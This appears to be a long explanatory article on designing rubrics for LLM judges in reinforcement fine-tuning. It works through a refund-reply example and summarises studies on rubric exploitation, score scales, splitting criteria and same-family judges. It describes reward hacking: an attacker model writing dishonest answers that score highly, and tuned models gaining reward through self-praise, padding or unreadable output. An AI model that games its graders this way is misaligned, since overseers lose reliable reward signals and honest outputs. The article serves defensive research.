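| Step 2: add a test | "The reply gives a dollar figure equal to the one in the order record. It gives a date or a number of working days that matches the record; 'soon' fails. It apologises for the fault the customer reported." | Empty headings, vague dates and wrong amounts | Unapproved vouchers, two pages of policy, self-praise |
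| Step 3: cover the omissions | Step 2, plus: "The reply promises nothing beyond the order record, has at most 80 words and does not comment on its own quality. If the amount is wrong or missing, the score is 0." | Extra promises, padding, self-praise and blank replies | A curt reply that meets every line |

Step 1 clarifies the subject, and step 2 clarifies what counts as success. Code could now check the amount and the word limit, which leaves the judge fewer decisions. Step 3 deals with omissions, and its last sentence settles one conflict by putting the amount first.

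The reply "Sorry the kettle arrived broken. $38. Five working days." meets every criterion in the final version of the rubric, yet no support manager would send it. The judge might have marked it down for not being "professional", but the company removed that word in step 1 because nobody had defined it.

Step 3 also introduces criteria that a reply meets by not doing something, and judges sometimes misread those. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested its judges on a criterion that an answer should pass only if it asks no follow-up questions, using an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the answer. The refund company could test for this error by giving its judge a reply that offers a voucher.

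### Does clearer wording change the verdicts?

A clean test would keep the answers fixed, vary how vague the rubric is, and count the false positives. No published experiment seems to do exactly this, and the closest ones measure agreement instead.

*Agreement Without Alignment* had five judges from three providers score the same answers under several versions of a rubric. In the main version, a language model had rewritten the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses left it at 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten. Agreement with human experts didn't improve (0.501 before and 0.494 after). On medical answers and on chat, the rewriting had no effect large enough to meet the study's own standard,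 though for the medical answers it changed only 5 of 34 rubric criteria.

A likely reason is that the model doing the rewriting couldn't know which reading the experts had in mind. If the refund company asked a model to define "professional tone", it might get a definition that every judge applies the same way but that its support managers don't share. *Agreement Without Alignment* suggests using the judges' disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a small set of human labels.

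Clearer instructions can bring a judge's scores closer to human scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores for student essays with human scores, before and after giving the judges added context and three scored examples for each criterion. On word choice in one set of essays, the additions raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.547 to 0.507. A company that switches to a different judge therefore can't assume that wording that helped the old one will help the new one.

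### How often do rubrics written by a model fail?

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, so many research teams have a language model do it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics would reward a dishonest answer over an honest one.

Each task pairs a question with a small packet of evidence that can't support the kind of answer the question asks for. One asks for a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The packet reports no trials on preventing infection and gives no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain why the evidence doesn't support one. A hidden certificate for each task lists what an honest answer must include and what it must not claim.

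The test has four stages:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest answer by the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

Qin and colleagues count the rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer $a^*$ scores at least as high as the honest answer $a_0$ and also violates the certificate:

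$$J(a^*; r) \ge J(a_0; r) \quad\text{and}\quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score out of 100 and $r$ is the rubric.

On the ivermectin task, a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 15 points for a percentage with one decimal place, 15 for not hedging, and another 20 for the figure 0.0 per cent, on the reasoning that without trials the probability is zero. The attacker answered 0.0 per cent and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

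This rubric is clear, but it resolves a conflict in the task the wrong way. The task required both a definite number and faithfulness to the evidence, and no answer could provide both.

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Exploited, 150 tasks (%) | Exploited, 45 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17 | 69 |
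| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |
| Reference: certificate turned into a rubric | – | 0 |
| Reference: generic "be decisive" rubric | – | 64 |

Across the eleven models tested, the attacker exploited 8 to 26 per cent of rubrics on the 150 tasks. The rates on the hard tasks are high partly because Qin and colleagues picked tasks on which at least two of three earlier models had already failed. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. Opus 5's rate on the hard tasks fell from 36 to 22 per cent, and Sonnet 5's fell from 67 to 49. With 45 tasks, only Sonnet 5's drop is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it no longer is after correcting for the three models compared.

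The percentages also depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same 45 attacks, with the same rubrics, answers and scores. Claude Opus 5 found 33 per cent of the rubrics exploited, Gemini-3.8-flash 67 per cent and GPT-5.6-sol 76 per cent. Nobody has established which checker is right, so the ranking of the models is more informative than any single figure, and even the ranking might change with a different checker.

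Whether a rubric gets exploited also depends partly on luck. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks the attacker exploited some of the rubrics but not others. A customer who accepts the first rubric a model writes could easily get one that the attacker can exploit.

The refund company's final rubric has a similar weakness. Suppose an order record gives no payment date. A reply that says "We don't have a date yet, and we'll write when we do" fails the date criterion. A reply with an invented date should fail too, but it will only fail if the judge notices that the record has no date. The company needs to add a line saying that when the record gives no date, a reply passes if it admits that.

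### Attacking a rubric before training

The certificate shows what to fix in ImpossibleRubrics, but ordinary tasks don't have one. Yang and colleagues look for faults by attacking the rubric before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps.

In the attack step, a language model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but still fail the task. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the claimed fault exists and does serious harm. In the repair step, a model revises the rubric to catch the fault. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the new rubric preserves the other valid criteria.

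A reply that exploits the refund company's final rubric might read: "We're sorry your kettle arrived broken. We will refund $38 within five working days, once you post it back at your own expense." The reply includes the amount, the timing and an apology, and it promises nothing extra. But the order record doesn't require a return, so the condition is false. The company could fix the rubric by adding a criterion that the reply sets no conditions beyond those in the record.

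Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They counted how often the better answer scored higher under the rubric.

| Rubrics | Average accuracy on nine test sets (%) |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.11 |
| Attack step only describes possible faults | 71.69 |
| Attack step writes answers without deliberate faults | 72.80 |
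| ChasingTail, the best competing method | 73.97 |
| RubricArmor in full | 77.09 |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric brought less than a quarter of the full gain (second row). To get the full gain, the model had to write a bad answer that passed the rubric.

This is also some of the best evidence that wording matters, because the pairs of answers stayed the same. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from changing what the criteria said. Some of the improvement may come from content rather than clarity, since the method has models write the necessary facts and values into each criterion, which gives the judge part of the answer. The same rubrics also improved accuracy with five other verifiers, so the repairs aren't specific to the verifier used to make them.

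Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6 per cent before training, 18.2 with directly written rubrics, 22.8 with ChasingTail's and 24.3 with RubricArmor's. For Qwen3-4B, the most capable of the three, the results with directly written rubrics and RubricArmor's differed by only 0.7 points. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training and GPT-4.1 graded these tests, so preferences shared by the two models could account for part of the gains. Yang and colleagues did not count exploits during training, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

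The method runs up to seven rounds for each rubric, and a round with a successful attack and repair takes at least six model calls. If all seven rounds succeeded for every prompt, 2,000 prompts with one rubric each would need at least 84,000 calls before training started. The real number should be lower, because the method stops after three rounds without a change, and more than half the prompts stop that way. The refund company has only one rubric, so even seven rounds would take little compute.

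### Can a rubric be too precise?

Precise criteria show a model exactly what to imitate. Qin and colleagues found that seven of their eleven models wrote rubrics that the attacker exploited at least as often as the generic "be decisive" rubric, which failed on 64 per cent of the hard tasks. They suggest that a criterion such as "state the threshold" guides the attacker because it requires a claim that the evidence can't support.

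The rubrics made from the certificates were also specific, and the attacker exploited none of the 45. They list what an answer must not claim as well as what it must include. The same certificates defined what counted as a violation, so this isn't an independent test. Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models also wrote task-specific rubrics that did better than the generic one. A precise rubric seems dangerous mainly when it requires the wrong thing.

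The attacker also had the advantage of reading the rubric, which a tuned model normally can't do. In a small test without an attacker, Qin and colleagues had a model that never saw the rubric write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On all 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the top-scoring answer was honest. Choosing the best of five applies far less pressure than hundreds of training steps, so this doesn't show that training would be safe. It does suggest that a flawed rubric can be better than none.

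The objection that some qualities can't easily be defined is harder to answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges come closest to human raters where the rubric describes something visible in the text. Where the rubric's meaning seemed to depend on the raters' own conventions, such as which population of learners an essay belonged to, all the language-model judges differed from the raters in the same direction. The paper can't separate this explanation from others, such as a shared tendency to avoid top scores.

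People differ among themselves too. Pan and colleagues used data from human raters who compared answers on separate criteria and overall. When one answer was ahead on some criteria and behind on none, the rater's overall choice disagreed in only 0.6 per cent of cases. When they replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of other raters' scores, disagreement rose to 28.8 per cent. The raters' overall choices followed their own criterion scores, but they applied the criteria differently, and no rule for combining the scores can fix those differences.

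The refund company still needs a way to prevent curt replies. It could restore "professional tone" as a fourth criterion with a weight of 0.3, limiting it to 0.3 / 2.3, or about 13 per cent of the reward. That limit offers less protection than it seems to, because GRPO gives even a small preference full weight when replies tie on the other criteria. It would be safer to ban a few specific offences that the support managers agree on, such as blaming the customer or writing in fragments, and have the managers read a sample of replies to check for other problems.

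## Do score scales, anchors and finer criteria make a rubric harder to exploit?

If the refund company puts "professional tone" back into its rubric, it must also choose how the judge scores it. The judge could return pass or fail, a mark from 1 to 5, or a number from 0 to 100. The company could add score anchors, which describe what each mark means or give the judge example replies with their marks. It could also ask for one overall score or for separate verdicts on many small criteria (criterion granularity). Each choice affects which differences between replies reach the training algorithm, whether those differences reflect real quality or the judge's bias.

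### Fine and coarse scales

OpenAI and AWS give opposite advice on score scales. OpenAI tells customers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that rises gradually shows the training algorithm which changes helped. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge* (2026), an April post on its machine-learning blog, recommends pass/fail for judges that use a rubric, because it is more reliable and varies less than a scale of 1 to 10. Neither company gives measurements, and neither strictly follows its own advice. OpenAI's sample judge prompt has only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), and the judge in AWS's case study scores from 1 to 5.

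GRPO illustrates OpenAI's concern. Suppose all eight replies to a request state the wrong amount, but four give the right date. A judge that passes only fully correct replies fails all eight, so the model learns nothing from the request. A judge with five levels could give the four better replies a 2 and the rest a 1.

If each reply has a 5 per cent chance of passing, all eight fail in 66 per cent of groups (0.95⁸). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar loss in a run where the judge gave one pass/fail verdict on the whole rubric. About two thirds of the groups of eight answers had identical scores.

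A fine scale has the opposite problem, because it also lets small biases affect the score. Suppose the judge forms an unrounded score between 0 and 100, then reports the nearest level on its scale. Suppose also that a warm closing line adds 2 points to the unrounded score. In a group of equally good replies, the line changes the reported score only if those 2 points move a reply across the boundary between two levels. If unrounded scores are spread evenly over the range, this happens at each boundary in about 2 per cent of groups.

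| Scale | Boundaries between levels | Groups in which the line changes a score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the line changes a score, GRPO gives it the same advantage on every scale, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the step. A coarser scale therefore rewards the bias less often, but by the same amount each time. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the coarse scale would lose this benefit. On a pass/fail scale, the line would add 100 points in 2 per cent of groups, an average of 2 points, which is the same as on the finest scale.

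Coarse scales hide small improvements in quality as effectively as they hide small biases in the judge. They help when the judge's biases are smaller than the quality differences the company cares about. They can't help against a judge that accepts "Thought process:" as a complete answer, since that judge would pass it.

Real judges don't round as neatly as this, so the table is only a guide. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for AWS's claim about reliability. In that study, judges scored the same answers twice with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. GPT-5-mini repeated its score 80 per cent of the time on a 1-to-5 scale and 64 per cent on a 1-to-10 scale. GPT-5.4 did so 86 and 74 per cent of the time. However, the two scales were used for different tasks, and exact repetition is harder with more levels.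 The study also didn't test pass/fail scoring.

A finer scale doesn't necessarily make a judge agree more with people either. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several ranges on six sets of human-scored answers. Overall, judges agreed with people most on a scale of 0 to 5 and least on 0 to 10, the scale the refund company uses. The paper measured agreement on fixed answers, so its result may not predict what happens when a model trains against the scores.

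*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did compare score scales in training. It trained medical models with a few grouped criteria, and the judge gave each group either a pass/fail verdict or one of four levels of credit. Appropriateness, the score on the physicians' criteria, was 36.8 with pass/fail and 36.3 with four levels. Coverage, the usual HealthBench score, was 35.0 with pass/fail and 35.1 with four levels. These differences are well within the variation between random seeds. Finer credit within each group may have added little because the total, summed over several groups, already had enough possible values.

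This also suggests a way to follow both providers' advice. The judge can give a yes or no on each criterion, as AWS advises, and a formula can add the verdicts into a total that rises gradually, as OpenAI advises. The refund company's three weighted criteria produce seven different totals between 0 and 1. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, used this kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-14B on tasks that require many software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each response met each criterion, and the reward was the share of essential criteria met. On a separate test, the average share of required steps completed rose from 23.5 to 30.4 per cent. They did not train a second model on another scale, so the gain shows that this arrangement can work, but not that it works best.

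Another way to smooth a pass/fail verdict is to use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judgments give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result is still nearly pass/fail. Using the probability may even make exploitation worse, because the probabilities are rarely identical. If every reply passes, one with 0.995 still scores higher than one with 0.990, and GRPO will train the model toward the higher-scoring reply when nothing else separates them.

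With a pass/fail scale, a model could also exploit the score returned when grading fails. The AWS post advises customers to return a neutral 0.5 in that case, so that one error doesn't stop the run. If the other seven replies in a group scored 0, a reply that made the judge's output unreadable would get the highest score. The company could reserve 0.5 for network errors and return 0 when the judge responds but its verdict is unreadable.

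### Do judges follow the description of each level?

Anchors let the customer decide what separates one score level from the next. For tone, the refund company might define 5 as "names the customer's problem and answers the question directly", 3 as "courteous, but could have gone to any customer", and 1 as "blames the customer". If the judge used these descriptions, a reply could no longer gain a mark just by sounding a little warmer.

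Some descriptions of score levels constrain a judge more than others. In AWS's case study, a model reviews legal contracts and quotes the clause that each of its comments concerns. A comment must score 1 if the quotation doesn't come from the contract, and a program could check that. The upper levels distinguish "somewhat relevant", "relevant" and "highly relevant" comments, so the judge has to rely on its own standard for most of the scale.

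Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether it matters how the levels are presented. They changed only how the levels were labelled or the order in which the prompt listed them, and kept the answers and descriptions the same. The table shows results for two of their five judges on 2,780 answers. The correlations are with human scores.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores changed (%) | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: scores changed (%) | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
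|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (levels listed from 1 to 5) | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 0.584 | 46.2 | 0.522 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 0.595 | 34.9 | 0.483 |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18.2 | 0.563 | 30.5 | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 0.575 | 33.0 | 0.481 |

Li, Dou and colleagues didn't measure how many scores change when the original prompt is repeated. Kim and colleagues later did this for GPT-4o-mini on the same collection of answers, and about 6 per cent of scores changed. This instability therefore probably explains only a small part of the changes in the table.

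Li, Dou and colleagues recommend listing levels from best to worst or using letters, and warn against a random order. But GPT-4o's correlation was highest with the random order, so their own results don't support one rule for every judge.

Kim and colleagues changed the meaning of the numbers. They told the judge that 1 was excellent and 5 was poor, then converted each score $s$ back to the usual scale as $6-s$. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same converted score as before. To allow for instability, they subtracted the agreement between the ordinary and reversed prompts from the agreement between two runs of the ordinary prompt:

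$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini's judgements matched 90.1 per cent of the time when the ordinary prompt was repeated, but only 65.2 per cent when the scale was reversed. This gap of 24.9 percentage points was the largest on that test, while GPT-5.4's was 4.2 points. Across seven judges and five tests, 30 of the 35 gaps exceeded Kim and colleagues' tolerance of 2 points. GPT-4o-mini has been the training judge in several experiments on rubric rewards, including those of Gunjal and of Mahmoud.

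If a judge marks every reply one point higher, training is unaffected, because GRPO subtracts the group average. The presentation does harm when it changes which reply wins or pushes unequal replies onto the same mark. A correlation over thousands of answers to different prompts reveals little about either problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges favoured particular positions in the list of levels, and that this changed which answer came out on top even when average correlations stayed similar. Like the work of Kim and of Li and Dou, it tested fixed answers and did not train a model.

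Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer on both the ordinary and the reversed scale and averaging the two scores. If an answer gets 4 on the ordinary scale and 1 on the reversed one, the 1 converts to 5, and the average is 4.5. Averaging makes the score depend less on the direction of the scale without lowering agreement with people, but it doubles the number of judge calls. It also adds half-marks, so a customer who chose a coarse scale to hide small biases would end up with a finer one.

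### Would examples teach the model to copy them?

OpenAI recommends showing the judge examples of great, fair and poor answers. Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after a single example shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They had added a sample answer worth 4 points to a judge that scored a financial advice assistant.

In one study, judges were given one reference answer at a time, with a mark from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote the weaker references and checked each other's work. When the reference had a mark below 5, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give other answers a similar mark. A reference with full marks didn't have this effect and gave the best agreement with human scores. Adding it changed 45.5 per cent of GPT-4o's scores on the 2,780 answers, so a change in scores can be an improvement.

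If a judge's scores drift towards the score given to its example, more replies will tie, and small biases will decide the outcome in more groups. OpenAI's mixture of great, fair and poor examples might avoid this by giving the judge several scores to compare, but Li, Dou and colleagues didn't test a mixture.

Examples could also lead the tuned model to imitate their surface features, even though only the judge reads them. Suppose the refund company's full-mark example opens with "Thank you so much for bringing this to our attention." If the judge scores replies slightly higher when they resemble the example, that opening will give a reply an advantage over others that are otherwise equal. In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, giving the judge a reference answer improved the tuned model's HealthBench score, so the benefit can outweigh any such copying. They did not measure how closely the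 trained answers resembled the references in style.

The company could lower the risk by choosing two full-mark examples with different openings and lengths, and a low-mark example that is polished but states the wrong amount. Before training, it could test the judge with a wrong reply in the style of a full-mark example and a correct reply in another style. If the wrong reply scores higher, the example has led the judge to reward its style over accuracy.

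### Splitting criteria

A list of small criteria gives the judge narrower questions than a single overall score. It also removes a common error, where the judge passes a two-part criterion although the answer meets only one part. Suppose the refund company combines "states the amount and says when the money will arrive" into one criterion with a weight of 1.7, and keeps the apology at 0.3. The table compares this with separate criteria for the amount (1.0) and the date (0.7).

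| Reply | Combined, judged correctly | Combined, judge accepts half | Separate, judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount and apology, no date | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Right date and apology, no amount | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Splitting the criterion prevents a judge from giving either reply full marks by overlooking one requirement. But it also gives 0.5 every time to a reply that never states the amount, so the model can now gain from an incomplete answer even when the judge makes no mistake.

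*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the effect on training. When a formula adds up separate criteria, each one pays a fixed rate however hard it is to meet, so the model gains most cheaply from the easy ones. The alternative is to group criteria and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. If the chance of meeting each criterion is independent of the others, the expected reward then rises with the chance $p_i$ of meeting criterion $i$ at the rate

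$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell}W_\ell}\prod_{\substack{j\in I_k\\ j\neq i}}p_j$$

where $I_k$ is the group that contains the criterion, and $W_k$ is that group's total weight. The product is the chance that the answer meets everything else in the group.

Suppose the refund model usually states the amount and apologises but rarely gives a date, and the company puts all three criteria in one group.

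| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Rate, added separately | Rate, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Says when the money will arrive | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Apologises | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

With separate criteria, the reward for improving on the date is smaller than for improving on the amount, which the model already gets right nine times in ten. Grouping the criteria makes improving on the date worth the most, because the date is usually the only thing missing. But if the model met each of the three criteria only a tenth of the time, every grouped rate would be 0.01, and training would have almost no signal. For a weak starting model, separate criteria may be the only arrangement that provides one.

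The paper's test on edited medical answers shows how grouping changes these incentives before any training. In that test, harmless rewording moved the score by about one point out of 100. ProRubric, the paper's own method, groups the criteria and rewrites each group as one description that ends with a failure clause, for example that the group fails if the answer delays urgent care.

| Edit | Added separately | Grouped, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
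|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping stopped responses from earning points just for naming an item, but it hardly changed how many points they lost when the key advice was deleted, probably because a group that has already failed has no points left to lose. The failure clauses worked better against the unnecessary test, which no criterion had mentioned.

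### One score or many under training

In the training runs, ProRubric recovered slightly more appropriateness than grouping the criteria without rewording them, and about as much as a single score for the whole checklist. Removing its failure clauses lowered its score only from 36.8 to 34.5. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, ProRubric scored 45.8, compared with 29.5 for separate criteria.

In a repeat of the medical runs, the model trained on separate criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while the ProRubric model was still at 50.3. By the end, they had fallen to 23.8 and 35.3 respectively. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material continues to raise the total, and the ProRubric model's answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800.

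Gunjal and colleagues also got better results from one overall score than from a weighted sum. The result is more credible because two teams found it using different models, judges and prompts. In both cases, the judge read detailed criteria written for each prompt, so the finding supports asking for one score on a detailed rubric. The refund company's rubric, "accuracy, completeness and professional tone", lacks that detail.

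Detailed criteria also seem to help weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues trained models using judges of several sizes. The models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 on HealthBench when trained with a rubric, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 without one, and the gain was largest with the smallest judge. In a separate test without training, a rubric brought judges of every size closer to human preferences.

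More criteria raised the score too. A model trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9 per cent, and one trained on the full list 37.2. HealthBench mostly measures coverage, however, and coverage also rose in the runs where appropriateness collapsed. The extra criteria may have made the answers more complete without making them better for the patient. (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, a paper from the same month, July 2025, also favours checklists, but Gunjal and colleagues class it as preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.)

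None of these comparisons counted how often a trick worked on the judge under each arrangement. A single overall score could be more exposed to self-praise, because a judge that accepts the claim "this reply is accurate and complete" can raise the whole score, whereas with separate verdicts the claim has to affect each criterion in turn. Overall scores may have done better because they give less credit for easy additions, in which case the results are little evidence of how well they resist self-praise.

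Averaging scores can also penalise thoroughness. In AWS's contract review, the judge marks each comment on three qualities, and the reward is the average over all the comments. A model that raises only one serious problem and scores 5 gets a reward of 5. If it adds a second, valid but less notable comment that scores 3, its reward falls to 4. None of the three qualities covers problems that the model failed to raise, so training could favour a short list of safe comments over a thorough review.

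The best way to combine criteria also depends on the task. Adding up the criteria lowered the appropriateness of science answers. Grouping them or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Many of the science criteria asked for a specific derivation, and a judge may struggle to check several of those at once. In creative writing, adding up the criteria raised appropriateness by 16 points. It also scored higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1, on ResearchQA, a test of research questions where breadth is part of the goal. A customer who wants a broad survey can reasonably reward each extra point covered. The refund company has more reason to group the amount with the date, since a customer waiting for $38 needs both.

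## Is a judge from the same model family easier to exploit?

The refund company can write its own criteria and scale, but the tuning service may determine which developer's model applies them. All nine models that OpenAI lists as possible judges are its own. A customer can write a grader in Python instead, but that code has no network access, so it cannot send a reply to another developer's model. Anyone who follows the documented route to tune o4-mini against a judge therefore uses a same-family judge, meaning one from the same developer or model line as the tuned model. OpenAI's sample code uses o4-mini as the judge, so a customer who copied it would train o4-mini against an untuned copy of itself.

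| Service | Models it tunes | Judges it offers | Way to reach another developer's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Nine OpenAI models | None documented |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini, and GPT-5 by invitation | GPT-4o and o3-mini | Endpoint grader, in private preview |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | A built-in judge, or one that the customer's function calls | Lambda function |

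Microsoft's April post adds three GPT-4.1 models to the two judges in Foundry's documentation, but all five come from OpenAI. Foundry's Python graders have no network access, so they cannot call another company's judge. Its endpoint grader would have an outside service score each answer, but Microsoft does not publish the interface during the private preview. Bedrock gives customers the most choice of judge. AWS advises them to keep a Lambda function's external calls to a minimum, which implies that the function can make them. A company tuning Qwen3 32B could therefore use a judge from Qwen or from another developer.

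A same-family judge could be easier to exploit for three reasons. It may give higher scores to text that resembles its own (self-preference). It may share the tuned model's misconceptions and so miss the resulting mistakes (correlated errors). The tuned model may also have learned from text written by the judge or a closely related model, and so have picked up a style the judge scores highly (preference leakage). These mechanisms would affect training differently, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

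### Does a judge favour its own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran an early test in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by human writers, without being told who wrote each one.

The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, so they looked for contradictions between the judges. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 on the same pairs. These figures add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the judges agreed about quality. The total was more than 1 for every pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair was favouring itself. When the models scored one summary at a time, as a grader usually does, GPT-4 and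 GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference, while Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from all the sources.

GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90 per cent, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as evidence, but not proof, that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

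A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where an answer key or a test program can show which answer is right. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders.

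Most of the self-preference in strong judges was justified. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, that answer was right 96.6 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86 per cent of mathematics pairs and 73 per cent of factual pairs. Weaker judges tended to choose their own wrong answers less often.

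The 86 per cent may reflect the judge's own errors about the answers rather than a preference for familiar text. A judge that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will prefer an answer of 54 whoever wrote it. The figure also comes from unusual pairs, in which a strong model got the problem wrong and another model, often a weaker one, got it right. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful preference, which is consistent with the judge being wrong about the answer. Isolating self-preference would require showing the judge the same mistake in another model's words.

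Even a real self-preference might have little effect on training under GRPO, because a bonus that every reply in a group receives cancels out. Self-preference can affect training only when some replies in a group resemble the judge's writing more than others do. The experiments above compare answers from different models, so they don't measure how much that resemblance varies among one model's replies.

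### Shared blind spots

Correlated errors can change which reply wins within a group. Suppose an order record gives the payment date as 03/04. The refund company means 3 April, but the tuned model and the judge both tend to read it as 4 March. All eight replies in a group state the right amount and apologise, but six promise the money on 4 March and two on 3 April.

Under the company's three weighted criteria, the judge gives each of the six wrong replies 1.0 and each of the two right ones 0.65. GRPO then gives each wrong reply an advantage of +0.58 and each right one −1.73. With a judge that read the date as the company does, GRPO would give each right reply +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

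In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes like this. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

| Measure | Hugging Face, 349 models | HELM, 71 models |
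|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average pair (%) | 42.3 | 60.0 |
| Expected if wrong options were chosen at random (%) | 12.7 | 33.3 |
| Increase if both models come from one company (points) | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Increase if both share a base architecture (points) | 7.6 | – |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average (points) | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The increases come from a regression that estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant. On HELM, two accurate models from different companies share more errors than two average models from the same company. Using a judge from another developer therefore removes only some of the shared mistakes, and choosing a more accurate judge may restore some of them, although that judge will make fewer mistakes overall. Even unrelated models would agree on some wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more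 plausible than the rest.

Company names also don't always show which models are related. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

They then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. The same may happen in RFT, where the model being tuned is often weaker than its judge. But a judge with a detailed rubric or an order record relies less on its own answers, and the refund company could avoid the date problem by writing "3 April" in the record.

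### A style inherited from the judge

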